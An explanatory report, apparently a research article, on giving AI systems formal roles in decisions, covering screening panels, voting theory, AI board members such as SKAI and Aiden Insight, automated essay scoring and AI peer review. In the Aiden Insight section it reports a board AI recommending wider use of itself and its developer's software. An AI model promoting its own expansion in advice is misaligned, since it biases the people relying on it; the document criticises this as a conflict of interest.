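| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because in each one reader flagged the scan and the other two passed it. The panel recalled women three times as often when the lone reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI, but it found cancer in the recalled women less than a sixth as often.

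The figures are good evidence that the panel gave too much weight to radiologists' flags. When the AI had not flagged a scan, the panel recalled 623 women and found 18 cancers, about one for every 35 women. When the AI had flagged a scan, the panel recalled 730 women and found 217 cancers, about one for every three.

The trial results are less conclusive about whether the panel gave too little weight to the AI. The panel dismissed 1,800 of the scans that only the AI had flagged, and the results do not show how many of those women had cancer. If very few did, the high cancer rate among the women the panel recalled reflects its skill at picking out the AI's correct flags, but if many did, they missed an early diagnosis because the panel was too cautious. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to check for missed cancers after a follow-up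 period.

The type of cancer also matters, because some early cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue would never cause harm. Counting only invasive cancers, the rate was still about four times as high after a flag from the AI alone (13 per cent) as after one from a single radiologist (3.07 per cent), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

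Panels may favour a colleague's flag because the colleague is there to defend it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar procedure, in which the two radiologists who read the scan and a programme director hold a consensus meeting. A radiologist who flagged the scan can point to a shadow and explain the concern. When only the AI has flagged it, both radiologists have already decided that the scan looks normal, and nobody in the meeting has a reason to argue otherwise.

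### The cost of a shared adviser

The mathematics of voting shows why copying an adviser can harm a group even when the adviser is better than any of its members. The Condorcet jury theorem applies to groups that choose between two options by majority vote. If the members judge independently and are equally accurate, and each is more likely than not to be right, the group's accuracy rises with its size and approaches 100 per cent.

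Copying an adviser can make each member of a group more accurate but the group as a whole less accurate. Seven independent members who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right answer by majority about 87 per cent of the time. If all seven copy an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, each member's accuracy rises to 80 per cent, but the group's falls to 80 per cent because it is now right only when the adviser is.

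People seldom copy all the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) discusses a standard model in which each voter copies a non-voting "opinion leader" with a certain probability and otherwise follows their own judgement. The table applies this model to the group of seven.

| Chance that each member copies the adviser | Group is right, all cases | Group is right when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
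| 0% | 87% | 87% |
| 10% | 88% | 77% |
| 25% | 87% | 55% |
| 50% | 83% | 20% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% |

A little copying does not reduce the group's overall accuracy, because the adviser is more accurate than the members. But as copying increases, the group's ability to catch the adviser's errors falls much faster than its overall accuracy. At 25 per cent copying, the group is right as often as it was without an adviser, but when the adviser is wrong, the group is right only slightly more than half the time. An organisation that monitors only overall accuracy would not notice the change.

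Adding members does not always solve the problem. When the adviser is wrong, a member votes correctly only by not copying the advice and then judging correctly. If members have a 25 per cent chance of copying and a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly on their own, each votes correctly with probability 0.75 × 0.7, or 52.5 per cent, so a very large group would still outvote the error. If members copy more than about 29 per cent of the time, that probability falls below half, and adding members makes the group more likely to repeat the adviser's mistake. Karge gives a general formula for this threshold.

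Karge also shows that if the adviser is exactly as accurate as the members, the correlation between two members' votes equals the square of the chance that a member copies the adviser. If members copy a quarter of the time, their votes would correlate at only about 0.06, which would be easy to miss in voting records.

If the seven members instead vote before seeing the same adviser's answer, and that answer settles every 4–3 split, the group is right about 91 per cent of the time. The adviser has a formal role, but the members' judgements stay independent. Giving an AI system some formal weight can therefore work better than giving it none and letting everyone read its answer first.

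Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar idea on more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI. Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had given without advice.

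The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data. It required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The advantage came mainly from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In these cases, people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person chose that answer 71 per cent of the time.

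When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did about 12 points worse than advice and about 17 points worse than people with no AI. People who had the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. The independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. Independent voting corrects more human errors but fewer AI errors than advice does, so it suits an organisation that wants the fewest errors overall rather than one mainly concerned with stopping the AI's mistakes.

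Consulting several AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 14 AI advisers are each right about 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations in which, with a moderate correlation of 0.5 in what makes them err, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5 per cent of cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that as the correlation nears 1, a committee of AI agents becomes no better than one agent, whatever majority it requires.

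A committee that sees five AI systems agree may think it has five independent opinions when it has little more than one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found in experiments that participants relied too much on panels of AI advisers that mostly agreed, and that a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Small panels improved accuracy compared with one AI, but larger panels brought no further gain.

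### Shareholder voting

Shareholders have long shared advisers. An investment fund may hold shares in thousands of companies and have to vote on directors and other matters at each one. Many funds therefore buy recommendations from proxy advisers, the best known being Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. These firms have no votes of their own in the companies they assess, but when many funds follow the same recommendation, it can affect how a large block of shares is voted. The result looks like the separate judgement of many investors, although it may reflect little more information than one adviser's report.

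The jury theorem fits shareholder votes only loosely. Investors have different aims, so there may be no single right answer, and a large fund casts far more votes than a small one. But investors who share an aim, such as electing competent directors, can still make the same errors if they rely on the same analysis.

In January 2026 J.P. Morgan ended its subscriptions to proxy advisers and began using its own AI system to guide its votes, according to *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, a report by the communications consultancy Kekst CNC (Estin, Capuano and Fallati, 2026). If other large investors build their own systems, shareholders might become less dependent on two proxy advisory firms. But Estin and colleagues expect most smaller institutions that want AI help to use ordinary chatbots, and they expect even custom-built systems to run on the major language models. Investors could therefore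 come to depend on the same models instead of the same advisers.

Estin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025, in which activist investors tried to replace some of a company's directors. The chatbots supported management in 37 per cent of their recommendations. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis had done so in 56 and 55 per cent of such contests. Management won outright in 59 per cent of the contests studied. Support for management ranged from 23 per cent for Gemini to 41 per cent for Perplexity. In 38 per cent of contests, the same chatbot changed its recommendation at least once when asked again.

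Despite these differences, the reason the chatbots gave most often for supporting either side was that ISS or Glass Lewis had done so. They cited this in 71 per cent of recommendations for management and 58 per cent of those for activists. A fund that replaces its proxy adviser with a chatbot may therefore still be following the adviser without knowing it or paying for the report.

The study has limits as a forecast. The chatbots answered after the contests were over, when news of the results was online. Kekst CNC also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need an AI strategy. Finally, an investor's own system might use different sources.

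Companies and activists can try to influence the sources a chatbot uses. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, and leading business media 6 per cent. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies and activists should issue more press releases. A company that learned to influence a popular model this way could affect the votes of every investor who relied on it.

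## What has happened where boards and cabinets gave an AI system a seat?

Several boards and governments have given an AI system a seat, but they have published almost nothing about whether it changed a decision. The table compares the three cases best documented by official sources.

| System | Formal power | Reported use | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna (Kazakhstan), since September 2025 | One vote on a board of eight | Analysis, recommendations and, according to the fund's chief executive, voting | Attendance, but no votes |
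| Aiden Insight, International Holding Company (Abu Dhabi), since 2024 | Observer without a vote | Analysis and recommendations | Some recommendations, but not what the board did with them |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates, since January 2026 | Advisory member of the cabinet and federal boards | Analysis and technical advice | None in the official announcements |

### SKAI's vote

The government of Kazakhstan, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board from 26 September 2025. SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model and runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's companies. The fund gave it the board's documents going back to 2008.

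Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, which covers 2025, reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The fund attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" and does not explain why SKAI missed the seventh. The board decides by simple majority, usually after a committee has studied the matter. SKAI sits on no committee, so it had no formal part in the audit committee's review of 51 matters that year.

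The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) counts SKAI as a member, since only seven of the eight people it reports are human. If all eight vote, a motion needs five votes to pass. SKAI's vote would decide about 27 per cent of motions if the other seven each voted independently with even odds of yes or no, and far fewer on a board that usually agrees. Compared with a board of the seven people alone, SKAI can only block motions. A motion that the people support by four to three would pass without SKAI but fail if SKAI voted no, unless the chair has a casting vote.

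SKAI's first meeting, in October 2025, looked more like an analyst's presentation. According to the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI's contribution was a set of figures on the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers. The purchases had risen by 75 per cent in a year to 721 billion tenge, and SKAI forecast that the total for 2025 would be well above plan. The account also gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year. Unless many producers shared a contract, at least one of those numbers is wrong, and it is unclear whether SKAI or whoever wrote the account made the mistake.

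The government's account does not mention a vote, but the fund's chief executive has said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Neither that statement nor the fund's annual report shows how SKAI voted, whether it ever disagreed with the human members, or whether its vote changed a result. The fund could answer all three questions by publishing the result of each vote with and without SKAI.

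Even a complete voting record would not show how SKAI's advice influenced decisions. The fund says it used AI in 2025 to process board materials and prepare recommendations. If directors follow these recommendations, the record may show unanimous decisions that would have been the same without SKAI's vote.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform that analyses past decisions and the fund's investments, and credits it with "ensuring continuity in management decision-making". Continuity may be useful on a board whose members change often. But a system that draws on the board's decisions since 2008 might also tend to recommend similar ones, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing its recommendations.

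The fund also uses the SKAI name for an assistant that brings together more than 35 AI agents for work such as procurement, finance and legal support. It plans to extend these agents to the companies it owns. Its target is for up to 70 per cent of decisions to be "taken with AI support" within two years. The fund doesn't define AI support, which could mean anything from a search through old contracts to a recommendation that managers routinely accept. These decisions would far outnumber the 79 matters the board considered in 2025, so most of SKAI's influence may eventually be outside the boardroom.

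### The legal objection

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a "natural person", meaning a human being, to be a director. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers SKAI's appointment a breach of national law.

The fund defended the appointment in a written reply to an association of minority shareholders. Ospanov (2025) explains the fund's argument in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis by a Kazakh law firm. A separate law governs the fund and provides that the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. The fund reads this to mean that the government, as sole shareholder, may elect any member it chooses, including an AI system.

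Ospanov replies that this provision specifies only who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The fund's own law also applies ordinary company law to the fund except where it sets a different rule, and it sets none on eligibility. If the power to elect removed every restriction on candidates, the government could also make another company a director, which Kazakhstan's general company law does not allow. Ospanov's argument is stronger, because the power to elect directors does not normally override the rules on eligibility.

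Ospanov is concerned with whether anyone could overturn the board's decisions, and does not dispute SKAI's appointment. The law allows two kinds of challenge. A director who missed a meeting or voted against a decision can go to court if the board broke the required procedure. A shareholder can do so if an unlawful decision harms the company or the shareholder's own interests. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a dissenting director is the more likely challenger.

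The fund's board has the power to set the terms of large bond issues and approve major purchases and sales of shares. Investors who buy the fund's bonds or form joint ventures with it are neither directors nor shareholders of the fund, but they could lose money if a court cancelled a decision their deal depended on because SKAI took part in it. Ospanov therefore advises them to seek a written promise of compensation if that happens.

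The board can decide by absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots without meeting. The vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive to form a quorum. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it would count towards the quorum. If a person signs for SKAI, this might also break the rule that directors may not hand their duties to someone else.

The fund's board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote and five in person. SKAI took part in six, so at least one of those must have been an absentee meeting. Somebody must have entered or recorded SKAI's position, but the annual report does not say who or how.

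The people who operate SKAI also choose what information it receives, because they upload the documents and set up the system for each meeting. If they work for the fund's managers, the managers have some control over a member of the board that is supposed to supervise them. A written rule on who may change SKAI's instructions and a log of every change would reduce this risk, but neither appears in the fund's descriptions of SKAI.

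### An independent director?

In company law, an independent director has no close ties to the company or its management. According to Ospanov, the notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange stated that SKAI was elected as an independent director. The fund also introduced it as a "digital independent member". But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* names four people as the independent directors and lists SKAI only as a member.

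The second description is more accurate. SKAI has no salary or career to protect, which removes some of the pressures on a human director, but it is closely tied to the organisation it is meant to oversee. The fund supplies its data, and one of the fund's companies supplies its computers. Counting SKAI as independent would also have let the fund report a larger share of independent directors without adding a person to check on management.

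The fund's companies now describe the appointment more cautiously. *Relationship with the Government*, a chapter in the national railway company's 2026 draft Hong Kong listing document, calls SKAI an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis". A pilot normally needs a measure of success, such as the number of errors found in board papers or decisions that directors reconsidered, but the fund's reports on SKAI do not give one.

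The authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and he was replaced on 1 December, according to Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. The president has ordered proposals for a wider reform of the fund. The detention is not evidence for or against SKAI, but the new management will have to decide whether to continue the pilot.

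### Aiden Insight

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, made its AI system a board observer, which avoided the question of whether software can be a director. IHC (2024) announced that the system, Aiden Insight, would attend board meetings without a vote and offer analysis during discussions. Its tasks included assessing risks, supporting strategic planning and monitoring compliance and ethics.

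IHC has published more about its system's advice than Samruk-Kazyna has. When it introduced a second version, IHC (2025) listed recommendations that the system had given the board after the results for the first quarter. These included

- organising the group in a more tax-efficient way,
- keeping investment spending disciplined,
- watching risks in technology and energy,
- putting more emphasis on information technology and AI, and
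- building Aiden's own insights into all of IHC's governance processes.

Most of this advice is so general that it would be hard to tell whether the board had followed it. A board that stayed disciplined about spending may have intended to do so anyway. A recommendation to sell a particular business by a certain date would be much easier to trace.

The last two items raise a conflict of interest. IHC developed the second version with a technology company called aleria, and the recommendation named aleria's software as the means of carrying it out. A board would know to discount a human consultant's advice to buy more consultancy, and the same caution should apply when a system's output favours wider use of that system, whatever produced the output.

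Aiden's supplier also had close ties to IHC from the start. The Emirati AI company G42 built the original system with Microsoft's help. Elbahrawy (2024) reports in *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs IHC, controls a business empire that includes both IHC and G42. IHC's praise for the system is therefore weak evidence that it works.

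IHC's revenue was 41 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The company attributes the growth to its operations and acquisitions, and it introduced the second version only after those results, so the growth cannot be evidence that the recommendations helped. IHC does not report whether the board adopted any of them.

### Advisory members in the UAE government

The United Arab Emirates has applied the observer model across its federal government. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* announces an advisory place for the National AI System on the cabinet, a ministerial council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system's job is to analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes these memberships in the present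 tense, but gives no examples of the system's work.

In September 2026 the cabinet approved another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare the proposal with practice abroad and make recommendations. The announcement does not explain how this system relates to the National AI System.

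The 32 advisers may provide far fewer than 32 independent opinions, because they draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources" and may all run on the same model, which the government doesn't name. Restricting the sources keeps unreliable material out but gives whoever approves them influence over what the cabinet hears.

Using related AI systems on many boards makes their errors more serious. For example, a minister may win a federal board's support for a proposal and then take it to the cabinet. If an AI system advised at each stage, the cabinet may think two bodies have checked the proposal independently when both relied on the same faulty analysis.

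At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from AI agents. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The announcement does not make clear how much the agents will do. They may only draft and circulate what ministers have already decided, which is clerical work. But if they can prepare a decision that takes effect unless a minister objects in time, the advisory label would no longer fit well.

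The government has published many figures on its digital services, including 308 million online transactions in a year, but these do not measure AI advice to ministers. It would be useful to know how many proposals ministers changed or rejected after receiving the system's assessment, and what happened to those they approved against its advice. Cabinets usually keep such discussions secret, so outsiders may never see this evidence, but the government could still collect it for its own use.

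### Titles that overstated the system's role

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL would vote on investments alongside its human board members. A managing partner said VITAL helped the board make more "logical decisions", according to Elbahrawy.

VITAL was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm later described it as an observer. But the firm also said its partners had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If they kept to that agreement, VITAL had a veto over new investments, which is more power than an equal vote. It could not make the partners invest, and they could presumably have ended the agreement at any time.

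In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. The decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained legally answerable for it.

Diella's influence over public contracts also depends more on how officials use it than on its title. It would be decisive if they had to accept its ranking of the bids, but minor if they only used it to find missing documents. Researchers could in principle test Rama's promise with procurement records, which can show how often officials follow a system's ranking, how many companies compete for each contract and what the government pays. The appointment is not evidence that any of these improved.

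### What directors may hand over

Company law usually lets directors get help with their work but holds them responsible for the result. Samruk-Kazyna applies this rule to its human committees, so board members remain responsible for the board's decisions even when a committee advises them. It would be strange if advice from SKAI relieved them of responsibility when advice from their audit committee does not.

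When an AI member votes, there is also no one directly answerable for its vote. If a bad investment passes by five votes to three and one of the five is SKAI's, the four directors who voted for it are not excused. They can be asked to justify their votes and might face legal action. But nobody cast the fifth vote in a personal capacity, and Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law".

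Under Australia's Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable if the advice came from certain sources, such as an employee, a professional adviser or another director. The director must also have acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. Software is not one of the listed sources, so a director who relies on advice from an AI system cannot count on the presumption, but may still have acted reasonably.

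The requirement of an independent assessment resembles the first condition for an effective influence cap, which is that people form their own judgement. The Federal Court of Australia applied a similar standard in 2011 to the directors of Centro, a property group, who had approved accounts that listed more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Management and outside auditors had checked the accounts, but the court held that the directors also had to read and understand them.

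In 2026 the same court considered directors' private reliance on AI summaries in *ASIC v Bekier*, a case the corporate regulator brought against former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment. The reasoning in *Centro* suggests where such reliance becomes risky. A director can use a summary to find the most important parts of a 600-page board pack, but one who reads only the summary will miss whatever it leaves out and have no way of noticing. If several directors use the same tool, they may all miss the same warning.

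### AI advice without a seat

Private use of this kind is probably much more common than formal membership. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this was "very uncommon". Other boards use AI to summarise papers and tidy minutes. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse papers before meetings.

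Some of these uses could affect decisions more than SKAI's vote does. McEnteggart said some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. In those cases a system with no seat settled the outcome, as COMPAS may have done for divided pairs in the experiment on predicting reoffending. At another company, a director asks an AI system to argue against every proposed acquisition. The practice may bring out risks colleagues are reluctant to mention, but it has the same weakness as the experimental devil's advocate that opposed every prediction.

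Most of this evidence comes from people with something to sell. Birchall's interviewees include the heads of Diligent and Board Intelligence, which both make software for boards. Both are enthusiastic about AI in the boardroom, which makes it more notable that the chief executive of Board Intelligence called giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap". In her company's survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49 per cent of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should keep making.

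One advantage of a formal seat over private use is that the board knows the system is involved. The minutes can record its advice and its vote, and directors can ask who configured it. When a director consults a chatbot at home, colleagues may mistake the chatbot's argument for the director's own. A board could require members to disclose such use and keep the AI output with the meeting papers. That would record how much AI advice reached the board, though directors might then be less willing to admit they had asked for it.

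## What has happened where an AI score or review gets a fixed share of an assessment?

Organisations that give an AI system a fixed share of an assessment usually bring in another person when the human and the AI disagree. This catches many errors by either one, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake. How often that happens depends on details such as who marks first and how large a gap counts as disagreement.

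### Essay examinations

ETS, the American non-profit organisation behind the GRE test for graduate-school applicants, uses a program called e-rater to help score essays. The program identifies features related to writing ability. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman, a researcher at ETS, proposed using e-rater only to check human scores. Under this "check score" rule, described by Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), one person scores the essay and ETS compares the result with e-rater's. If the two are close, the human score stands. If not, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. The final score would therefore "always be based solely on human raters", as ETS put it. ETS adopted the rule for the GRE in 2008 and called in a second person when the gap reached half a point on a six-point scale, according to the test-preparation company PowerScore.

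ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later compared six ways of computing scores in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, and argued for combining human scores with machine scores from e-rater. In a simple version, the final score is the average of the human and machine scores when they are close, and the average of two human scores when they are not. The machine score then has half the formal weight on most essays, though its effective weight also depends on how much the machine's scores vary.

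To see how the two rules handle a machine's bias, suppose an essay deserves a 4, but the machine overrates essays of this kind and gives it a 5. Human raters give it a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 a quarter of the time. If the human's and machine's scores differ by more than one point, a second human scores the essay, giving it a 4 on average.

| First human score | Chance | Gap from the machine's 5 | Final score, machine only checks | Final score, machine contributes |
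|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 2 | 3.5 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Average | | | 4.125 | 4.375 |

Human raters working alone would average 4. The check-score rule raises this to 4.125, even though all the points come from people, because the machine's score triggers a second human rating when the first is strict but not when it is generous. When the machine's score also counts towards the result, three times as much of its bias reaches the final score.

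A half-point threshold would lower the contributory average to 4.125 but leave the check-score average unchanged. Tightening the threshold cannot remove the remaining error under either rule, because that error comes from essays that the human and the machine both score too high by the same amount.

This kind of bias occurred on the GRE, where e-rater gave most groups of test takers almost the same average scores as human raters did, but scored essays from mainland China much higher. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study that found similar inflation on the TOEFL, ETS's English test, for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of them may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters could easily see were off-topic. A newer AI grader scored Asian American students lower than human raters did.

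Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that the check-score rule had prevented these differences from harming test takers' GRE scores. They also found that e-rater added up weighted features, while human raters seemed to apply conditional rules. A person might decide that no off-topic essay deserves more than a 2, however well written, but in a weighted sum good grammar can make up for a missing argument. Human raters and e-rater therefore make somewhat different mistakes, which is necessary if one is to catch the other's.

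ETS also tested the rule with a deliberately worsened e-rater. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) simulated a version trained on weaker test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5 to 8 per cent, but agreement between the final writing scores improved, probably because more essays received two human readings, and an average of two is more reliable than one score. Under a check-score rule, a biased machine therefore mainly costs the organisation money, as long as its bias makes it disagree with human readers.

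It is harder to tell how much e-rater counts on the GRE today. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) says essays receive an e-rater score as part of their evaluation, but gives no rule for disagreements. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a test-preparation guide, describes a contributory rule like the one in the example. The rule has mattered more since September 2023, when the GRE went from two essays to one, because a second essay can no longer reduce the effect of a scoring error in the first.

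ETS has gone further on the TOEFL, where its AI engine has scored the speaking and writing answers since 21 January 2026, according to its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026). ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine. TOEFL Resources, a blog for test takers, quotes another ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample. The blog reports that both a person and a machine used to score every answer.

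ETS (2024) calls its scoring process "human-in-the-loop" because people score the training examples, validate the model and monitor it afterwards. But if people review only a sample, most test takers receive a score that no person has checked.

### A university's essay readers

Virginia Tech began using a rule similar to ETS's check score in the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Applicants write four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one AI reader score each essay, and a second person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). The university says it uses the AI to confirm the human score, and its staff make all admissions decisions.

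If the human reader gives an essay 10 and the AI gives it 7, a second person reads it. If the human gives it 9 instead, the gap is only two points, so no second person reads it. An essay that deserves an 11 can therefore lose two points without a second reading if the AI also scores it too low.

The university presents the lower threshold as a safeguard. It is stricter, but less so than it appears. If two people make independent errors of the same typical size, they will differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either would differ from a perfectly accurate AI. A four-point threshold between two people is therefore about as strict as a 2.8-point threshold between a person and such an AI.

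The old system also got a second human opinion on every essay, even when the readers agreed. The AI may be a less independent check than the second reader was. Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained it on past essays and the scoring rubric. If earlier readers favoured polished prose over an awkward but more revealing story, an AI that learned from their scores would probably do the same, and so agree with a human reader who shared their taste.

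An admissions newsletter, COWC's *College Admissions News*, quotes Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of enrolment, as saying that the AI score comes from a majority vote of three language models. The university found that this arrangement produced the least bias and the smallest disagreement with human readers. A vote can discard one model's odd result, but low disagreement is an ambiguous goal for a system meant to catch human errors, because an AI that repeated every human mistake would never disagree with the readers.

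Virginia Tech's announcements date from July 2025, before the first applicants went through the new process, so they describe how it was meant to work. Judging the first cycle would require data on how often the second person was called in and whether that person's score was closer to the first reader's or the AI's. The university could also give a second person a random sample of the essays on which human and AI agreed, to find shared errors that would not trigger a second reading. All of this assumes that human readers score each essay before they see the AI's score. If they see it first, they may move their own score towards it, and the gap that should trigger a second reading may never appear.

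### Reviews without a score

Scientific conferences have tried a different cap, letting the AI comment on papers but not score them. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Producing them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits.

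Each paper had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Senior committee members read these along with the AI review and decided which papers should continue. Authors whose papers continued could answer all the reviews before the final decision, but those whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the reviews together with the rejection. A mistaken AI criticism could therefore do the most harm to papers rejected in the first phase, because their authors had no chance to correct it.

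In a voluntary survey of reviewers and senior members, 13.8 per cent of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent disagreed. If three people read each AI review, and each had an independent 13.8 per cent chance of changing their view, the reviews would have changed at least one reader's view on about 36 per cent of papers. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, as shown by the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

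Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and overemphasised minor problems. Nearly half of the reviewers and senior members agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and a similar share agreed it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

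Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by planting 783 errors in published papers. It found 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did best on errors of technical correctness (76 per cent) and worst on those about a paper's significance (45 per cent). One stage of the system had found 53 per cent of the significance errors, but some of these never reached the final review. A committee member who took an AI review that reported no errors as a sign that a paper was sound would often have been wrong.

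Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot cannot show whether the reviews changed which papers the conference accepted. A year earlier, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had run a randomised trial of a more limited tool, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The tool commented on what reviewers had written instead of on the papers. Its comments encouraged reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed out where a paper already answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

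The system commented on a review only after the reviewer had submitted it. Its comments appeared about an hour later, and only that reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see them. The system was not given the reviewer's scores, and reviewers were free to ignore its comments. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system replied that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

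| Outcome | No AI feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer revised the text of the review | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Reviewer changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewer changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Conference accepted the paper | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The feedback had a large effect on what reviewers wrote but little, if any, on how they judged the papers. Neither average score changes nor acceptance rates differed significantly between the two groups. But the trial could have been too small to detect a modest effect on acceptance. With roughly 3,850 papers in the group without feedback and 7,700 in the group with it, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about three percentage points.

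The revised reviews also seem to have been better. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose those pairs from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, and reviewers overall adopted only 17.7 per cent of suggestions.

ICLR's cap probably worked because reviewers had recorded their opinions before they saw the AI's comments, and because those comments did not judge whether the paper was good. AAAI's AI reviews did assess the papers, so a reader could easily infer a verdict from the list of weaknesses even though the reviews gave no score.

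### Grant proposals marked for rejection

Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI to screen applications for its biomedical research grants, and people check only the proposals it marks for rejection. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds roughly one in 20. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the foundation and its contractors built the system.

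Three language models, trained on past proposals and their peer-review scores, each place a new proposal in a top, middle or bottom class. If all three place it in the bottom class, two experienced reviewers look at it. The foundation removes the proposal only if both reviewers agree that it is weak. If either expresses a reasonable doubt, it goes to full peer review with all the proposals the models did not flag.

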